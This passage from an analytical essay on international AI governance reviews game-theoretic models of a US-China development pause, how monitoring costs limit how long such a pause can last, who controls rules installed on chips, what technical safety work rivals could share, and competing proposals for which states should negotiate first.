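| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
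| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states have much the same problem as players in the minimum-effort game, because in a wide range of cases each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. When one state is clearly ahead, the main obstacle is the state behind, which may race because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

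The two models differ on which state is the least willing because they assume different kinds of agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume an agreement that is worth the same to both powers, so the leader has to give up its advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is still ahead when both states pause, so the laggard gives up its best chance of winning. Negotiators may have to compensate the United States if they propose equality, or China if they propose a freeze.

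Sharing the benefits would be one form of compensation. If the loser of the race gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, evenly matched states might pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. But the laggard has to believe that the leader will share after winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly recognise the danger. But the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump has since revoked one of them, President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. They acknowledge that their model covers only two states, each making a single choice, and leaves out domestic politics. They expect that adding states would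 make a moratorium less likely.

### How long could a pause last?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, has proposed that the United States and China agree on terms in 2029, pause the most advanced AI development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests how long such a pause would remain worthwhile for both countries.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and the total doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore catches up faster, even if neither country's known AI systems have changed.

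Before monitoring costs are subtracted, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and 1 if the rival does. Compared with cooperating, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. As the time available to respond shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep that chance at 32 per cent, which raises monitoring costs.

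| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this model, an agreement can last at most 18.9 months, because after that the burden of monitoring exceeds the benefit of cooperation and the countries would no longer both agree to continue. If the leader would have 60 per cent of the control after a race, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the limit falls to 2.9 months.

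Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. Requiring both countries to do equal amounts of safety research, and verifying that they do, extends it to 25.5 months. If the cost of monitoring doubles, or the follower has as much computing power as the leader, no agreement can start. The model also implies that countries could gain time by limiting their total computing power as well as stopping the development of new models.

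None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The model also assumes that any detection of cheating is accurate and public, and that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

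The results also depend on the assumed level of danger, and the 18.9 months are based on fairly mild risks. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so the leader can't deter the follower from cheating. With risks even milder than those behind the 18.9 months, cooperation brings so little benefit that it stops being worthwhile almost immediately. The main lesson, that monitoring has to become faster or cheaper as a pause goes on, holds over a wider range of assumptions than any of the dates.

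### Who could tighten or end a compute limit

Aarne and Petrie also consider who would control the rules installed on the chips. One option is to give each of a few major powers a veto over every update. Updates that add restrictions would then depend mainly on the power most willing to take risks, and a larger group would probably include a more risk-tolerant one. This closely matches the original form of the ceiling effect.

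The chips could change the fallback, however. If the installed rules expired and the chips locked until every approver signed an update, a power that wanted looser rules could no longer benefit from delay. But any approver could then threaten to shut down the whole AI industry by withholding its signature, and a government that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting one approver, or a majority, extend the existing rules. This would prevent a shutdown but make delay attractive again.

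Ending an agreement raises a similar problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how governments might relax a cap on the computing power used to train a model. If the cap expires on a fixed date unless all members renew it, the state most eager to resume can end it by not renewing. If the treaty has no exit terms, international law normally requires every party's consent to end it, which favours the most cautious state. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for development to continue safely. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This would take some power from both the most eager and the most cautious states, but they would probably fight over who runs the organisation.

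### What two rivals could share safely

A compute limit requires rivals to work together on ways of checking it, and some technical work is safer to share than the rest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four dangers, which are that cooperation may make AI more capable generally, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They conclude that researching verification and writing common protocols are less risky than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models together. The 22 researchers relied on judgement rather than a test, and they did not compare the benefits.

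This is fairly encouraging for compute commitments, because a method for proving how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to make anyone's AI better. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's equipment and security, so the parties would have to limit what inspectors can see. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors that could record only a set amount of detail. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses, to guard against hidden flaws.

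Aarne and Petrie propose another solution for rivals that don't trust each other's engineers. Each side would make its own security processor, and every chip would contain both. If the two processors' outputs differed, the chip would lock. Other countries could trust these chips as long as they did not suspect the two sides of working together.

Governments could begin incident sharing by agreeing on a definition of an incident and a list of what they should tell each other. Neither requires access to a rival's models, so this would be safe. It would also be useful, since the US-Chinese channel still lacks such a definition.

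Joint evaluation is harder, because a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Rivals can share simpler tools. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, because it could explain the devices without revealing how its weapons worked. Rivals can probably also share general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, without revealing sensitive information.

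What is technically safe may still be politically difficult. Before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for US-Chinese talks. Seven were former American officials with experience of such talks, and they gave only nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The other six had taken part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety and were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The group was small, and Kimmel found its members through personal contacts and referrals.

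AI's possible help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked near the top when Kimmel combined feasibility with importance. This is consistent with the warning about dangerous tests, because two governments can discuss a threat and how they limit it without exchanging the tests.

### The United States and China first

Several people want the US and China to go first, but they disagree about what the two should do. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose regular exchanges between technical experts on how they test models and reduce risks. Other countries could join later, in a network without regulatory powers. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want a negotiation, and they rule out either side adopting a safety measure only because the other does.

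This would avoid many quarrels, but it would give up the main advantage of an agreement. A country that will restrain itself only if its rival does too needs a conditional promise, and in the experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels such promises greatly increased contributions. Technical exchanges may change what a government thinks is in its own interest, but they can't help when both governments want restraint and neither will go first.

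Others are more ambitious. The South China Morning Post reports that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, wants the two countries to lead in making rules for military AI. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute sees a case for starting with the two powers, because a global convention on the subject seems unrealistic at present, and would like them to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds.

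Sun Chenghao's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) proposes extending the existing promise of human control over nuclear weapons to the other nuclear powers and then taking it to the UN. Sun regards even the unproductive Geneva meeting of 2024 as a meaningful step. His plan would require little new from some nuclear powers, since Britain and France had already made similar commitments by May 2024, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also describes a growing international consensus on the principle. Russia's agreement would add more, but the plan's success would show only that a shallow commitment can spread, not that a compute limit could.

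The most serious risk of starting with these two governments is that they will talk for years and agree on nothing. Kimmel notes that both may want talks to look responsible, to have something to announce after a summit, or to delay binding rules. They may also agree on a phrase that each understands differently. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, for example, he may mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users. Kimmel still favours talks, beginning with one or two subjects where the two governments' interests coincide.

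China may also be unwilling to accept limits while it is behind. Kimmel observes that Beijing seems to be trying to match American nuclear forces before negotiating over them, and may regard a proposed AI pause as an attempt to contain its rise. This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a freeze is least attractive to the party that is behind.

### Democracies first

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another, while denying the technology to adversaries. Less naturally aligned countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

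Amodei's proposal is sequential accession with a trade restriction, much like the ozone agreement. But its two aims may conflict. Amodei wants to attract other countries, and also to put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments that stay outside. China could reasonably conclude that the coalition aimed to defeat it, whatever safety standards it met.

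The models also give mixed support for denying China technology. In Gan's model, if the follower learns from the leader at half the rate, it takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. This gives inspectors longer to catch cheating and would make a later pause easier to sustain. But a wider gap makes the leader less willing to accept equality in Aarne and Petrie's model, and the laggard less willing to accept a freeze in the other model. A coalition that denies China technology might therefore make it harder to reach an agreement, while making compliance easier to monitor.

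A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Amodei's proposals overlap with Anthropic's commercial interests. For instance, restrictions on China would hold back some of the company's competitors. The overlap is a good reason to examine the proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Jordan Ryan gives a more fundamental reply in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation. Ryan argues that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to the places where the dangers are, which may well be outside the coalition, and states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Supporters can answer that the coalition need not be the final arrangement, but this requires a believable way for China to join.

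### The United Nations or the middle powers first

Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start a special process on verifying AI agreements. The states most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body belonging to no single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The General Assembly can start such a process by majority vote, but it can't make the United States or China open their data centres. Ryan cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model of broad participation, yet the two superpowers negotiated its main articles between themselves before other states could amend them. He acknowledges that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after years of work, and replies that governments should therefore start early. This is a good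 argument for designing inspection methods at the UN now, but a weaker one for negotiating the limits there first.

Middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea could instead begin without either superpower. They could fairly quickly agree on definitions, reporting forms and tests of public models, as members of the network of institutes did when they tested AI agents without the United States. But a cap on the largest training runs would achieve very little if it covered none of the countries that carry them out. The group would have real power only if it included countries that the superpowers depend on for chips or chip-making machines, and the superpowers might punish those countries for using that power.

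### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, advised Washington before the May 2026 summit to talk to China but avoid any binding commitment. Its *AI Dialogue with China* warns, with two historical examples, that agreements can leave the states that keep them at a disadvantage. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without limits, the others had spent years designing their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly broke it.

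R Street argues that AI is even harder to control because it has no measure comparable to a battleship's tonnage. A model's parameter count is indeed a poor guide to what it can do. But a compute agreement would count chips and calculations, which are closer to tonnage, although better algorithms would gradually make any such limit less meaningful. The Soviet case is a strong argument against signing a ban that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against a ban that inspectors can check.

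R Street would prefer something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped the two sides communicate without restricting their weapons. Yet the two governments set up that hotline by signing a memorandum in 1963, so even this modest goal may need a written agreement. A hotline also would not be enough for two states that would each pause if sure the other would too. Each would need evidence that the other had stopped, and rules that let it collect that evidence.

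### Excluded states and the hosts of chips and data centres

Ryan's complaint about legitimacy applies to a deal between Washington and Beijing at least as much as to a coalition of democracies. Many poor countries have weak hospitals and poorly protected computer systems, so they could suffer badly from a disaster they had no part in causing or preventing. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states one collective vote on changes to the rules. This would give those states a reason to cooperate, but if the vote included a veto, they would become another party that could block stricter rules.

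Some states without leading AI companies have a practical as well as a moral claim to take part. Finke imagines a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO, and considers a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw with four months' notice to stay ahead of the newcomer. If Finke is right, a single country with money, electricity and a supplier of chips could bring down an agreement between the strongest powers.

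The members could try to prevent this by tracking the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, advanced chips and large data centres, with inspectors in the factories. The United States and China would need help from places such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and from any country where foreign companies build large data centres. A compute commitment may depend on these hosts even if they never train a leading model. They could demand something in return for cooperating, perhaps chips or access to the best models. The two powers could agree on the size of a cap without the hosts, but should bring them into the talks before deciding how to inspect for compliance.
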